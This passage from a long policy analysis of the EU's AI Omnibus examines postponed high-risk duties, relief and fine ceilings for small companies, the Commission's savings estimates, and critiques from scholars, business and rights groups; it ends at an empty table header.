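The product's own law must give equal or better protection on the point in question, and the limit must also leave the Act's overall level of protection as high as before. The Commission has to specify which systems and duties the limit covers and on what terms.

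These tests will be easier to meet for some duties than for others. The law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout a product's life, so the Commission could plausibly lift much of the AI Act's version of that duty. Lifting the duty to check training data for bias will be harder, because product-safety laws mostly cover physical harm rather than discrimination.

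Parliament and the Council have three months to block a decision and can extend that to six. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to make these decisions. If the Commission waits until its deadline of 2 August 2027 to adopt its decisions, manufacturers may not have a final answer until February 2028, six months before their duties begin. Until then, they have to prepare for duties that the Commission may later remove.

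### Testing and outside assessment of products

The original Act allowed companies to test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox, but only if the systems were listed in Annex III. As the Commission proposed, the Omnibus extends this to products such as medical devices and toys.

The Commission wanted interested governments to sign testing agreements with it for cars, aircraft and other products that stay largely outside the Act. The final law instead lets each member state set up its own testing framework, as long as it tells the Commission first. Governments can cooperate on a joint framework but do not have to. A carmaker may therefore face different testing rules in Germany and France, which is the kind of inconsistency Draghi complained about.

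Manufacturers also depend on the outside bodies that assess their products. A body that already assesses medical devices, for example, can now check the AI in them for 18 months while it seeks approval under the AI Act, if it has shown that it is competent to do so. It can also seek approval under both laws with a single application if the product law has a procedure for this. These measures ease the shortage of approved assessors without changing what they check.

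### Staff training

Since February 2025, every company that provides or uses AI has had to take measures to ensure, as best it can, that its staff know enough about AI. The deal softens this requirement. A company must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but it does not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

A supermarket chain that uses a ranking tool should still explain to its recruiters what the tool does and where it goes wrong, but it does not have to prove that each recruiter understood. The deal does reduce the company's duty, but by less than one might expect from the argument over it, because the old rule also required only a company's best effort.

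The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. These may help companies more than the new wording does, because the main problem with the old rule was that companies didn't know how much training was enough.

### A shorter registration entry

Providers must still register a system in a public EU database if it has a use listed in Annex III but is exempt from the high-risk tier. The Commission wanted to drop this duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it. They removed two of the nine items in the entry: a summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and a list of the member states where it is on sale.

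Leaving out the summary saves a provider very little work, because it still has to write down its reasoning and show it to an authority on request. The public loses more, because researchers and campaigners can still see which exemption a company claims but not its argument for it.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

To find out whether a hiring tool treats ethnic minorities unfairly, a company usually needs to know the ethnicity of the people it tests the tool on. The GDPR generally forbids companies to process such data, along with data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The original AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, and only where processing the data was strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

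The Commission proposed to extend the exception to all providers and deployers of AI, and to drop the word "strictly". Parliament and the Council accepted the extension but restored the strict test. For companies that the original exception did not cover, the bias must also be likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

The safeguards from the original Act apply to everyone who uses the exception. A company must show that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not work. It must also secure the sensitive data, limit who can see them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

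The deal newly allows companies to use sensitive data to check the AI tools they use for bias, but doesn't require them to. A supermarket chain can now check for itself whether a tool that ranks applicants disadvantages Muslims, instead of relying on the maker's word. But it may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, so it can tell the maker that the tool is biased but cannot hand over the records that show it.

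The timing also helps companies. The original exception was among the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postpones. Parliament and the Council moved it to the front of the Act so that providers can use it now to prepare for December 2027.

### Impact assessments and information from suppliers

Public bodies and some private companies, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them. Many must also carry out a data protection assessment under the GDPR. The original Act said the rights assessment should complement the data protection assessment. The Omnibus makes clear that a bank can refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, in its rights assessment, and the AI Office's template must allow for this. The Commission had not proposed the change. It avoids some repetition, but the bank must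 still answer the same questions.

The deal also clarifies that a high-risk product meeting the main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also meets, under certain conditions, the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. This was already the rule, but it appeared only in the Cyber Resilience Act, so a company reading only the AI Act could have missed it.

One amendment makes the Act stricter. If a recruitment agency turns a general text-analysis system into a tool for ranking applicants, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original supplier has to help it comply. The Omnibus specifies that this help can include providing technical documentation, explaining the system's known weaknesses and giving access for tests, and it adds fines for suppliers that refuse. Suppliers can still avoid the duty by stating clearly that customers must not turn their systems into high-risk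 ones, and many will probably do so.

### The changes side by side

Only the new start dates and the marking deadline are simple postponements. The exemption for existing systems removes more duties than any other change, although it looks like a transitional rule. The effects of the product changes depend largely on what the Commission does by August 2028.

| Subject | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Final law | Effect |
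|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Annex III duties | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a readiness decision; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | Postpones |
| Start of Annex I duties | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a readiness decision; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | Postpones |
| Unchanged high-risk systems already on sale | Exempt if on the market before 2 August 2026 | Exempt if on the market before the duties begin | As proposed | Removes duties for systems first sold between the old and new dates |
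| Marking by existing generative systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 | Postponed; now in force |
| Safety components | "Safety function" undefined | No change | Must be meant to reduce risk, or be dangerous if it fails | Mostly clarifies |
| Products assessed by a third party only for risks such as radio interference | Can be high-risk | No change | Not high-risk on that ground | Removes |
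| AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law | No change | Machinery law, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | Moves duties to another law |
| AI in other regulated products | AI Act and product law | No change | Commission can limit duplicate duties | May remove duties later |
| Staff training | Ensure sufficient AI literacy, as far as possible | Authorities encourage it | Support its development | Weakens |
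| Registration of exempt systems | Nine items | None | Seven items | Removes two items |
| Sensitive data for finding bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | All providers and deployers, if necessary | All providers and deployers, if strictly necessary | Adds a permission |
| Reuse of data protection assessments | Rights assessment complements them | No change | Rights assessment can refer to or copy them | Clarifies |
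| Help from original suppliers | General duty to cooperate | No change | Specific kinds of help, with fines | Tightens |

### A hiring tool first sold in October 2027

Suppose a software company releases a tool that ranks job applicants. It sells the first copy to a supermarket chain on 15 October 2027 and never changes the design.

Under the original Act, the Annex III duties would have applied for more than a year by then. The company would have had to meet all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, before that first sale. The supermarket chain would have had to assign people to oversee the tool. It would also have had to tell applicants it was using such a system. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* tracks this duty as a right of the people affected.

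Under the Commission's proposal, the tool would have had to comply if the Commission had declared the standards and other support ready before mid-April 2027, because the duties would then have begun before the sale. If the Commission had decided later or not at all, the tool would have been exempt.

Under the final law, the tool is exempt because it reached the market about seven weeks before 2 December 2027. The company can sell the same tool to a second chain in 2029 without carrying out the assessment. Neither chain has to meet the Act's high-risk duties for deployers, so applicants lose their right under the Act to be told about the tool, but they keep their rights under the GDPR and anti-discrimination law.

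Small changes to the facts lead to different results:

| What happens | When the tool must meet the high-risk rules |
|---|---|
| First sold in October 2027, design unchanged | Never |
| First sold in October 2027, significant redesign in March 2028 | From the redesign |
| First sold in October 2027, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| First sold in January 2028 | Before the first sale |

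The last row shows a drawback that the official case for the Omnibus leaves out. A rival that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to pay for full compliance, while the older tool's provider does not. Draghi complained that regulation protects established companies from new ones, and this exemption will do the same for a while.

The advantage should fade for most software. A company that rebuilds its model every year would soon lose the exemption, and some employers may insist on a tool that has passed the assessment. The advantage will last longest for products that rarely change, such as hospital equipment that a manufacturer sells for a decade.

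The exemption also discourages some improvements. If the supermarket chain uses its new right to test for bias in 2028 and finds that the tool marks down older applicants from ethnic minorities, the software company may have to redesign the model to correct it. The redesign could count as a significant change, which would make every high-risk duty apply at once. The company would keep the exemption if it left the biased tool as it is.

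## Which smaller companies get lighter duties, and how much lighter?

The AI Omnibus sets the same new deadlines for companies of every size, but some of its other changes depend on size. The AI Act already had lighter rules for SMEs. Parliament and the Council extended several of them to small mid-caps, and gave most SMEs a concession that only the very smallest firms had before.

### Who counts as small

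The Omnibus adds two definitions to the Act, both from Commission recommendations. The newer one comes from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025).

- **SME** (Recommendation 2003/361/EC): fewer than 250 staff, and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet total (total assets) of no more than €43 million.
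- **Small mid-cap, or SMC** (Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099): not an SME, fewer than 750 staff, and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet total of no more than €129 million.

A company has to stay under the staff limit but under only one of the two financial limits, as the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce's *EU Policy Note Omnibus IV* explains. A software company with 200 staff, €60 million in turnover and €20 million in assets is therefore still an SME.

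Almost every company in the EU is an SME. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, counts 26.1 million SMEs, of which 94 per cent are microenterprises with fewer than ten staff. It counts only 38,000 SMCs, but these are most of the companies that EU law used to treat as large. EUbusiness puts the total number of large companies at 43,420, so only about one in eight of these remains large under the new definition.

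The Commission created the category because companies that outgrew the SME limits immediately faced the rules for large companies, a "cliff-edge" that can discourage growth, according to Portugal Global's *EC proposes to cut in annual administrative cost for companies*. *Towards a Competitive Edge* (Lausberg, Otero-Iglesias and colleagues, 2024), published five months before Draghi's report, called this reluctance to grow a "Peter Pan syndrome". It proposed raising the SME limit to 500 staff and creating a new category for companies with 500 to 3,000. The EU instead kept the SME definition and added one category above it.

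The cliff-edge argument is plausible but fits only a minority of the companies that benefit. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), around 20 per cent of SMCs were SMEs three years earlier. Most of the others have probably been above the SME limits for some time, so they get permanent relief from what the Commission describes as a transitional problem.

The AI Act's definition of a small mid-cap will also differ from those in other EU laws. For the fourth omnibus package, Parliament and the Council raised the limits to fewer than 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. Parliament approved that text on 24 November 2026 by 572 votes to 44, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese* reported, and the Council still has to adopt it. A company with 900 staff could get relief from the GDPR's record-keeping rules while counting as large under the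 AI Act. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) adds that capital market rules will use different criteria again. Draghi had complained that the Commission had no agreed definition. The EU is about to have at least three, and the Commission will have five years to report on whether to bring them closer together.

### What each group gets

| Measure | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
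|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | As before | New |
| Quality management in proportion to size | As before | As before, but the Act now names them |
| Simplified quality management | Formerly microenterprises only; now SMEs without partner or linked enterprises | No |
| Priority in the AI Office's sandbox | New | New |
| Priority and free access in national sandboxes | As before | No |
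| Lower fees for outside assessment | As before | No |
| Lower fine ceiling for banned practices | As before | No |
| Lower fine ceilings for other breaches | As before | New |

The simplified form is for a high-risk system's technical documentation. A company using it must still cover the same subjects as a large company, but can do so more briefly. Outside assessors must accept the form, but customers don't have to, so a supermarket chain can still ask for the full documentation before it buys a hiring tool. The Commission must draw up the form, but the Omnibus sets no deadline.

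The rule on proportionate quality management changes very little. It now mentions SMEs and SMCs specifically, but the original Act already required every provider to match these internal procedures to its size.

Simplified quality management helps a company more, because it lets the company meet some of the requirements in an easier way. The Commission must issue guidelines on which requirements these are. The European Union had proposed such guidelines for both SMEs and SMCs, but the final law offers simplified quality management only to SMEs.

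An SME does not qualify if it has partner or linked enterprises. Broadly, two companies are linked if one controls the other, and partners if one owns at least 25 per cent of the other, with exceptions for venture capital funds and some other investors. This condition stops a large group from moving its high-risk AI into a small subsidiary to avoid the full procedures. But it also excludes a small company that opens a subsidiary in another member state, which is the kind of cross-border expansion Draghi wanted.

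Priority access to the AI Office's sandbox, a test environment that the Commission planned for 2028, will help few small companies. The AI Office can open it only to systems that it supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Few companies with under 750 staff have either. The maker of a hiring tool that runs on another company's model would have to apply to a national sandbox.

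The Omnibus gives SMCs priority only in the AI Office's sandbox, although Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) lists priority in national sandboxes among their new benefits. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to get the national sandboxes running.

Apart from the caps on fines, nearly all this relief goes to providers. A shop with 30 staff that uses a high-risk hiring tool will have the same duties as a supermarket chain that uses it.

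### How the fine ceilings work

The Act sets three ceilings for fines, each with a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The ceiling is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for SMEs. The new Article 99(6a) also gives SMCs the lower figure, but only for the breaches in paragraphs 4 and 5 of that article, not for the banned practices covered by paragraph 3.

| Breach | Ceiling in the Act | SME with €40m turnover | SMC with €140m turnover, before | The same SMC now |
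|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (paragraph 3) | €35m or 7% | €2.8m | €35m | €35m |
| High-risk and most other duties (paragraph 4) | €15m or 3% | €1.2m | €15m | €4.2m |
| Misleading information to authorities (paragraph 5) | €7.5m or 1% | €0.4m | €7.5m | €1.4m |

For the SMC in the table, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties falls from €15 million to €4.2 million, which is 3 per cent of its turnover. The old ceiling was hard to defend because it equalled almost 11 per cent of the company's turnover, while a company with €10 billion in turnover risks at most 3 per cent.

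For banned practices, the SMC still risks a fine of €35 million, a quarter of its yearly turnover. The SME rule would have limited it to €9.8 million. The difference became more important on 2 December 2026, when the ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent began to apply. The ban also covers image generators whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions against such use, so a company can break it without intending to.

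For breaches of the high-risk duties, the sudden jump in the fine ceiling now comes at the SMC limit instead of the SME limit, and it is smaller. Under the original Act, an SME with €50 million in turnover faced a ceiling of €1.5 million, which rose tenfold to €15 million once it outgrew the category. Now the ceiling rises in step with turnover, to €4.5 million for an SMC with €150 million, and jumps to €15 million when the company becomes large. The ceiling for the SMC in the table would rise from €4.2 million to €15 million if it became large by hiring more staff, even if its turnover stayed the same. For banned practices, the jump is still at the SME limit, from €3.5 million to €35 million.

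Parliament and the Council could have removed the jump in maximum fines for breaching high-risk duties by capping every company's fine at 3 per cent of turnover. This would not have changed the cap for companies with turnover above €500 million, because 3 per cent of their turnover already exceeds €15 million.

These figures are maximums. When authorities set a fine, they must consider whether an SME can survive it, and the Omnibus extends this requirement to SMCs.

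### What the Commission expects companies to save

The Commission estimated that its original AI Omnibus proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million a year. The estimate has five parts and predates the changes that Parliament and the Council made.

| Change | Commission's calculation | Saving per year | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less paperwork for SMCs | 1,250 companies × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5m | Adopted |
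| Later high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600m | €68–204m | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| No duty to train staff in AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75m | Duty softened |
| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 | €0.15m | Duty kept, with two items fewer |
| More supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7m, for public authorities | Adopted, with exceptions |

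Relief for small mid-caps (SMCs) makes up less than 1 per cent of the Commission's estimated savings. Between half and three quarters of the savings come from abolishing the staff-training duty, but Parliament and the Council kept a weaker version of it. If the weaker duty and the shorter registration save companies nothing, the total falls to between €74 million and €210 million. The actual savings should lie between that range and the Commission's estimate.

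The training estimate depends on a guess. The Commission surveyed companies that had signed its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early for the Act. About 36 per cent of them put the yearly cost of the duty at €10,000 or less. The Commission then assumed an average of up to €1,000, because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many companies would train their staff anyway. That reasoning is sensible, but the survey gives no basis for choosing €1,000 over €500, and using €500 would halve the largest item in the table.

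The estimate for later duties comes from the same survey, in which the Commission asked how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of over 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. The other 40 per cent gave no figure. Taking the middle of each range, using 80 per cent for the top group, and counting those who gave no figure as expecting no increase gives the Commission's average of 34 per cent. Excluding those who gave no figure raises the average to 57 per cent.

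The Commission may therefore have set this saving too low, but it had very few answers to work with, since the exact percentages would fit a group of only 15 respondents. Companies will also save the money only if the standards are ready by the new dates. Otherwise, they will face the same extra cost in December 2027.

The European Commission's calculation for SMCs seems to contain a mistake. It starts with 38,000 companies and assumes that 41 per cent use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules affect 10 per cent of the developers. That gives about 520 companies, but the Commission reports 1,250. It probably forgot to apply the 41 per cent, since the result without it is about 1,270. With 520 companies, the saving falls to about €1 million a year.

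The Commission did not estimate how much money simplified quality management would save, although it expects this to help more companies than the relief for SMCs. It estimates about 7,000 beneficiaries by applying similar assumptions to the 1.57 million SMEs that are not microenterprises. The actual number will be lower because the calculation does not exclude SMEs with partner or linked enterprises.

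These savings are small compared with the cost of the high-risk rules. The Commission's original impact assessment for the AI Act put that cost at €100 million to €500 million a year for providers, plus about €100 million for checking that systems comply. Those were upper estimates that assumed standards would be available. The €2.5 million saving for SMCs is at most 1.25 per cent of the combined cost.

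The headline saving and the original cost measure different things, although they appear similar in size. The original cost does not include the training duty, which Parliament and the Council added after the impact assessment. The later dates spare companies an extra cost rather than reducing the original one. Even the full headline saving is only about 1 per cent of the simplification drive's annual savings target.

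An SMC saves about €2,000 on each high-risk system, which is unlikely to decide whether a company with tens of millions in turnover launches a product. The lower fine ceiling could matter more to the company's managers and insurers. The Commission's estimate leaves out that benefit, along with any extra growth from making the increase in duties less sudden when a company outgrows SME status, which was the main reason for creating the SMC category.

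The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the Commission's savings estimates for the digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided", and warns that other effects of the changes could outweigh the savings. The table supports the complaint, because it counts only savings for companies or authorities and leaves out what people might lose. This omission matters little for the SMC relief, since shorter paperwork takes little protection away from anyone, but it matters more for the delay, which also postpones the benefits of the rules.

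### Does a smaller company mean a smaller risk?

A company with 40 staff that makes a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, must ensure the system meets the same requirements as one made by a large company. The size-based relief affects how the company organises and records its work. The EU also requires every provider, whatever its size, to keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed to comply.

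The main argument for relief is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies most. Lausberg and colleagues argue that companies just above the old threshold were worst off, because they lacked the resources of large companies but got none of the exemptions for SMEs. Parliament and the Council made a version of this argument when they wrote that SMCs face administrative challenges similar to those of SMEs.

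According to the same recital, SMCs grow faster than SMEs and are more innovative and more digitised. That is odd support for the idea that they need help, although they may have become mid-caps because they grew fast. None of this shows that the rules held them back.

The main argument against relief comes from the AI Act's design, which sorts systems by what people use them for. A faulty hiring tool does the same harm to an applicant it wrongly rejects even if its maker has only 40 staff. Company size is also a weaker guide to reach in software than in most industries, since a small team can sell one tool to the largest employers in Europe. That team may also have less experience of testing than a large company, which would make its systems riskier.

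Parliament and the Council changed the GDPR in the fourth omnibus so that organisations with fewer than 1,000 staff will have to record data processing only if it is likely to pose a high risk to people. The AI Act's concessions on documentation and quality management, by contrast, apply only to high-risk systems, because only those systems have such duties. Companies must still meet these duties in a simpler way, which is safer than removing them as the GDPR change does for ordinary processing. The Commission could undo that safeguard with a badly designed form. If the form let a company leave out the results of its bias tests, an authority could not tell whether the company had done them properly.

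The weak point is the fine ceiling for start-ups, which dates from the original Act. A start-up with €1 million in turnover risks at most €30,000 for breaching the high-risk duties and €70,000 for a banned practice, even if it has raised €40 million from investors. Fines that small will not deter it. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw a system from the market, which would be a much heavier penalty for a start-up with a single product.

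The number of people an AI system affects would be a better guide to risk than the number its maker employs. The EU already bases the strictest duties for online platforms on how many users they have. A similar test would be harder to apply to a hiring tool, because the maker knows how many staff it has but may not know how many applicants its customers screen.

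## Does the deal go too far, or not far enough?

Draghi made several requests about digital rules in his 2024 report and in his speech a year later. The AI Omnibus meets one of them in full.

| Draghi's request | What the AI Omnibus does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the AI Act's high-risk stage until the drawbacks are clearer | Postpones it by 12 or 16 months, to fixed dates that do not depend on what anyone learns | Partly met |
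| Judge AI by what it does once on the market | Keeps the checks before sale | Not met |
| Remove overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR | Lets deployers reuse their data protection assessments, but companies still answer to both laws | Partly met |
| Extend relief for SMEs to small mid-caps | Gives small mid-caps shorter paperwork and lower ceilings for most fines | Met |
| Align national sandboxes | Adds common principles on how to run them and an EU-level sandbox, but leaves joint national ones optional | Partly met |
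| Simplify the GDPR radically | Leaves the GDPR as it was; Parliament has no position yet on the separate data omnibus | Not met |

The first row is debatable. The high-risk duties did not begin on 2 August 2026, so in that sense Draghi got his pause, but he wanted the EU to use the time to find out what was wrong with the rules. The last row probably matters most for growth, because his best measurement of a digital law's cost to companies was for the GDPR. The Commission estimates that the request the deal meets in full is worth only about €2.5 million a year.

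Some critics complain that the rules are as hard to follow as before, and others that people have lost protection. Both can be right, because delaying a rule postpones its protection without making it easier to follow.

### The faults that a delay leaves in place

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act's main problems lie in its design. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she does not defend the old timetable, but she objects that the deal gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain".

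One of her examples is the harmonised standards, which the standards bodies are writing for all sectors at once. She doubts that one text can suit healthcare, policing and education. The deal's remedy is a further set of standards that combine the AI Act with product-safety law. Those should help makers of medical devices, but not makers of hiring tools, which no product-safety law covers.

She also points to the shortage of outside bodies qualified to assess a product under several laws. The deal lets a body apply once for approval under two laws, but Raposo notes that this helps only if enough qualified bodies come forward. Governments must first name the authorities needed to approve these bodies. Hanane Taidi, who heads the assessors' trade association TIC Council, told Euronews in November 2025 that many member states had missed the deadline for doing so.

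Her example from the rules for general-purpose models is weaker. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the deal doesn't change that threshold. She objects that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether they have passed it. But the threshold is aimed at those developers, and a company far below it doesn't need a precise count.

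Raposo had hoped for more on regulatory sandboxes. A company that joins one submits to close scrutiny and gets little in return. If it follows the agreed plan in good faith, it avoids fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and receives no tax relief. The deal changed none of this and gave governments another year to open their sandboxes.

She repeats a January 2026 complaint that the new EU-level sandbox gave data protection authorities no role, but Parliament and the Council had fixed that by the time she wrote. The AI Office must now involve those authorities whenever a test uses personal data, as national authorities already had to. Parliament and the Council left the Commission to decide how authorities from several countries will share the work.

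Lawmakers answer the general charge by saying that standards and authorities were late, so more time is needed. But Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies can prove compliance without harmonised standards, which are voluntary, while the Act cannot work without national enforcement. Whether the extra months help therefore depends heavily on governments that have already missed one deadline.

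Raposo is mostly right about Annex III systems such as hiring software, for which the deal changed the dates but little of the substance. She is less right about products, because Parliament and the Council narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved machinery to its own law and let the Commission remove duplicate duties.

That difference matters because overlap may be a bigger problem than the AI Act's own demands. In a white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Hacker, Kilian and Costas found that the greatest obstacle, especially for SMEs, was poor coordination between the AI Act and other EU laws. They drew on fifteen interviews and a workshop with people from business, universities and civil society. So few interviews can't show how common a problem is, and a German association of AI companies supported the work. Still, the finding fits Draghi's stronger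 complaint, which was about inconsistent rules.

### Bruegel's objection: more guidance and more waiting

Martens (2025) made an economic version of the objection in *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, written for Bruegel less than three weeks after the Commission published its proposals. He argued that the AI part of the proposals would add uncertainty for investors instead of cutting their compliance costs.

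He objected mainly to guidance. The AI Act had already produced a list of about two dozen implementing acts and guidelines, and the Commission was promising more. These texts take years to finish, and the industry working groups that draft them do not always represent everyone affected. Companies then treat the finished texts as law, although Parliament and the Council have no control over them.

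The final law calls for more guidance and secondary legislation, from examples of staff training to delegated acts on machinery. But Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring plans, so using the template will be voluntary.

They also defended guidance as a way to stop national authorities from interpreting the Act differently. That is a good reply, since differing interpretations are a large part of what companies complain about. But guidance prevents this problem only if it comes before companies have designed their systems, and some of it may come too late.

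Martens expected the legislation to take at least a year, but it took eight months. His forecast of another year or more for the guidelines still looks about right, because the main ones are due in August and September 2027.

Most of the inconsistencies Martens found were in the data omnibus. The Commission proposed a browser setting for cookies that would not have bound media companies, and he calls this exemption a loophole that would distort the advertising market. He also objects that the Data Act gives makers of farm machinery control over the data their machines generate, while a planned EU scheme for sharing agricultural data would give that control to farmers. The data omnibus would not resolve this conflict.

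Martens instead wanted room to experiment. He proposed opening the EU-level sandbox to AI development in general, as the start of a single European regime, and argued that customers punish bad AI faster than regulators can. Parliament and the Council did not take up his idea and limited the sandbox to systems that the AI Office supervises. His argument about customers holds for chatbots, which people can stop using, but not for hiring tools, because the applicants they reject never chose them.

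### Companies say simplification is slow

By the summer of 2026, businesses that had asked for less red tape were complaining about the EU's efforts to cut it. Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies for *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), and firms said the simplification drive was too slow, too costly and too complicated. Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, said the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of talks between officials. Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS thought the EU was "hardwired" to make rules and poor at removing them.

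These complaints concern the whole drive and don't apply well to the AI Omnibus, which was one of the quicker bills. Business has a better case against the bill's content, because industry wanted product makers freed from the AI Act's separate requirements and only machinery makers got most of that.

*The EU’s Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026) reports that Commission President von der Leyen, in her annual speech to Parliament, said 12 omnibus proposals were cutting burdens by around €17 billion a year. That is slightly below the figure Dombrovskis had given and, like his, includes savings from bills that are not yet law, so it does not answer the complaint about speed. Minutes later, Scott notes, she announced a new law on children's use of technology.

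### Does uncertainty cost companies more than the rules?

Raposo and Martens both say the deal prolongs uncertainty, and the rights groups that oppose it say much the same. If uncertainty costs companies more than the rules do, each new round of simplification could do more harm than good, even for business.

The only direct figures on the cost of this uncertainty come from the Commission's small survey for the AI Omnibus. Companies expected the lack of standards to raise their compliance costs by between a third and three fifths, which is a large increase but less than the cost of the rules themselves. The survey asked about late standards, though, not repeated amendments.

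Martens gives an example that points the other way. National data protection authorities disagreed about whether developers could train AI on public social media posts, and he writes that this delayed several advanced models in the EU by nearly a year. Losing a year of sales can easily cost a company more than compliance. But the delay arose because 27 authorities interpreted the same law differently, not because anyone had amended it.

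Companies' requests also suggest that amendments do not hurt them more than the rules do. The chief executives who wrote to von der Leyen in 2025 wanted a delay followed by further changes, and the businesses that spoke to Politico complained that change was too slow.

Small companies may see it differently. Raposo points out that uncertainty favours those with the lawyers, money and time to deal with it. Suppose a start-up spent €100,000 preparing its hiring tool for August 2026, as the law then required. It has gained nothing over a rival that waited. If the rival sells its own tool before December 2027 and leaves it unchanged, the rival may never have to spend that money.

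The evidence supports the claim that missing standards and disagreeing authorities make compliance considerably more expensive, and that for some products the wait can matter more than everything else. The broader claim often implied, that repeated amendments cost companies more than the rules themselves, is still a guess, and large companies do not act as if they believe it.

### The case that the deal takes protection away

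In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine rights groups, including Amnesty International, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, make the opposite case. They urged Parliament to reject the agreement in June, and they object to almost every part of it. The consumer organisation BEUC had also opposed reopening the Act in 2025, and one critic told Euronews that the EU should make compliance easier "instead of cutting down on consumer rights".

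The groups object mainly to the delay, which leaves people without the Act's safeguards for longer in areas such as work, education, policing and migration. They also think the delay fails to give companies the certainty it was meant to, because companies have to prepare anyway and would have been helped more by guidance and properly funded authorities than by a new date.

They object to the machinery exemption because safety law deals with injuries, while AI on a factory floor can also monitor workers, set their pace and treat them unfairly. The AI Act should still cover software for managing workers, even in a factory, because its use in employment makes it high-risk. For other AI in machinery, the Commission must add rules to the machinery law, but these will be health and safety requirements and may not cover discrimination.

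EDRi and its partners criticise even the ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which Raposo singles out as a good rule. They accept that the harm is severe, but say that legislators rushed the ban, bypassed the Act's own procedure for adding prohibitions, and risked pushing companies to block lawful sexual content and health information. The final wording partly addresses their criticisms, though not the one about procedure. The ban covers only realistic images, video or sound of identifiable people. If a system has another purpose, its provider breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

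Lawmakers reply that they kept the Act's protections and corrected the Commission's worst ideas. In *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the ALFIE research project, Philip Haynes describes Kokalari as the champion of less bureaucracy and McNamara as the advocate of civil liberties and the ban. The rights groups concede some of this. They are glad that fundamental rights assessments and registration for exempt systems survived, and that the attempt to take medical devices and toys out of the Act failed. But they call these results damage control, and warn that companies have learned to attack rules just before they take effect.

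### Does the delay lower protection?

Parliament and the Council write in the recitals that their changes do not reduce the AI Act's intended level of protection. In the long run this is largely true, because most of the high-risk requirements will be the same when they take effect. But they will not protect someone whom an AI system turns down for a job in 2027, before they take effect.

The people who lose out are those assessed by tools that companies first sell, or substantially redesign, between 2 August 2026 and 2 December 2027. The original Act already exempted older tools, and newer ones will have to comply.

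For job applicants, the exemption for unchanged tools already in use can matter far more than the delay. Suppose a supermarket chain starts using a new tool at the start of January 2027 and screens 30,000 applicants a year. By 2 December 2027 it will have assessed about 27,500 people without the high-risk safeguards. If it then uses the same tool unchanged for four more years, it will assess another 120,000 without those safeguards.

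The safeguards would not have been fully effective in August 2026, because standards and many national authorities were not ready. A company that follows a good standard in 2028 may well test its tool better than one that had to guess in 2026. During the delay, people keep their rights under the GDPR and anti-discrimination law, and the Act's bans still apply.

But companies can meet some of the postponed duties without a technical standard. A supermarket chain that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, can already tell them so and put a competent person in charge of the tool. Keeping those duties on the old timetable would have put little burden on companies.

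The delay therefore does lower protection, although the loss in the first months is smaller than the legal text suggests. EDRi does not estimate how many systems or people the delay affects. It predicts that providers will rush systems onto the market before the deadline, which is plausible because they would gain a lasting exemption, but the deadline is still almost a year away.

### What the data protection authorities asked for

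The most detailed official criticism came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), whom the Commission had to consult. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply as long as this did not weaken fundamental rights. The opinion addressed the Commission's proposal, so readers can check each point against the final law.

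| Recommendation or concern | Final law | Met? |
|---|---|---|
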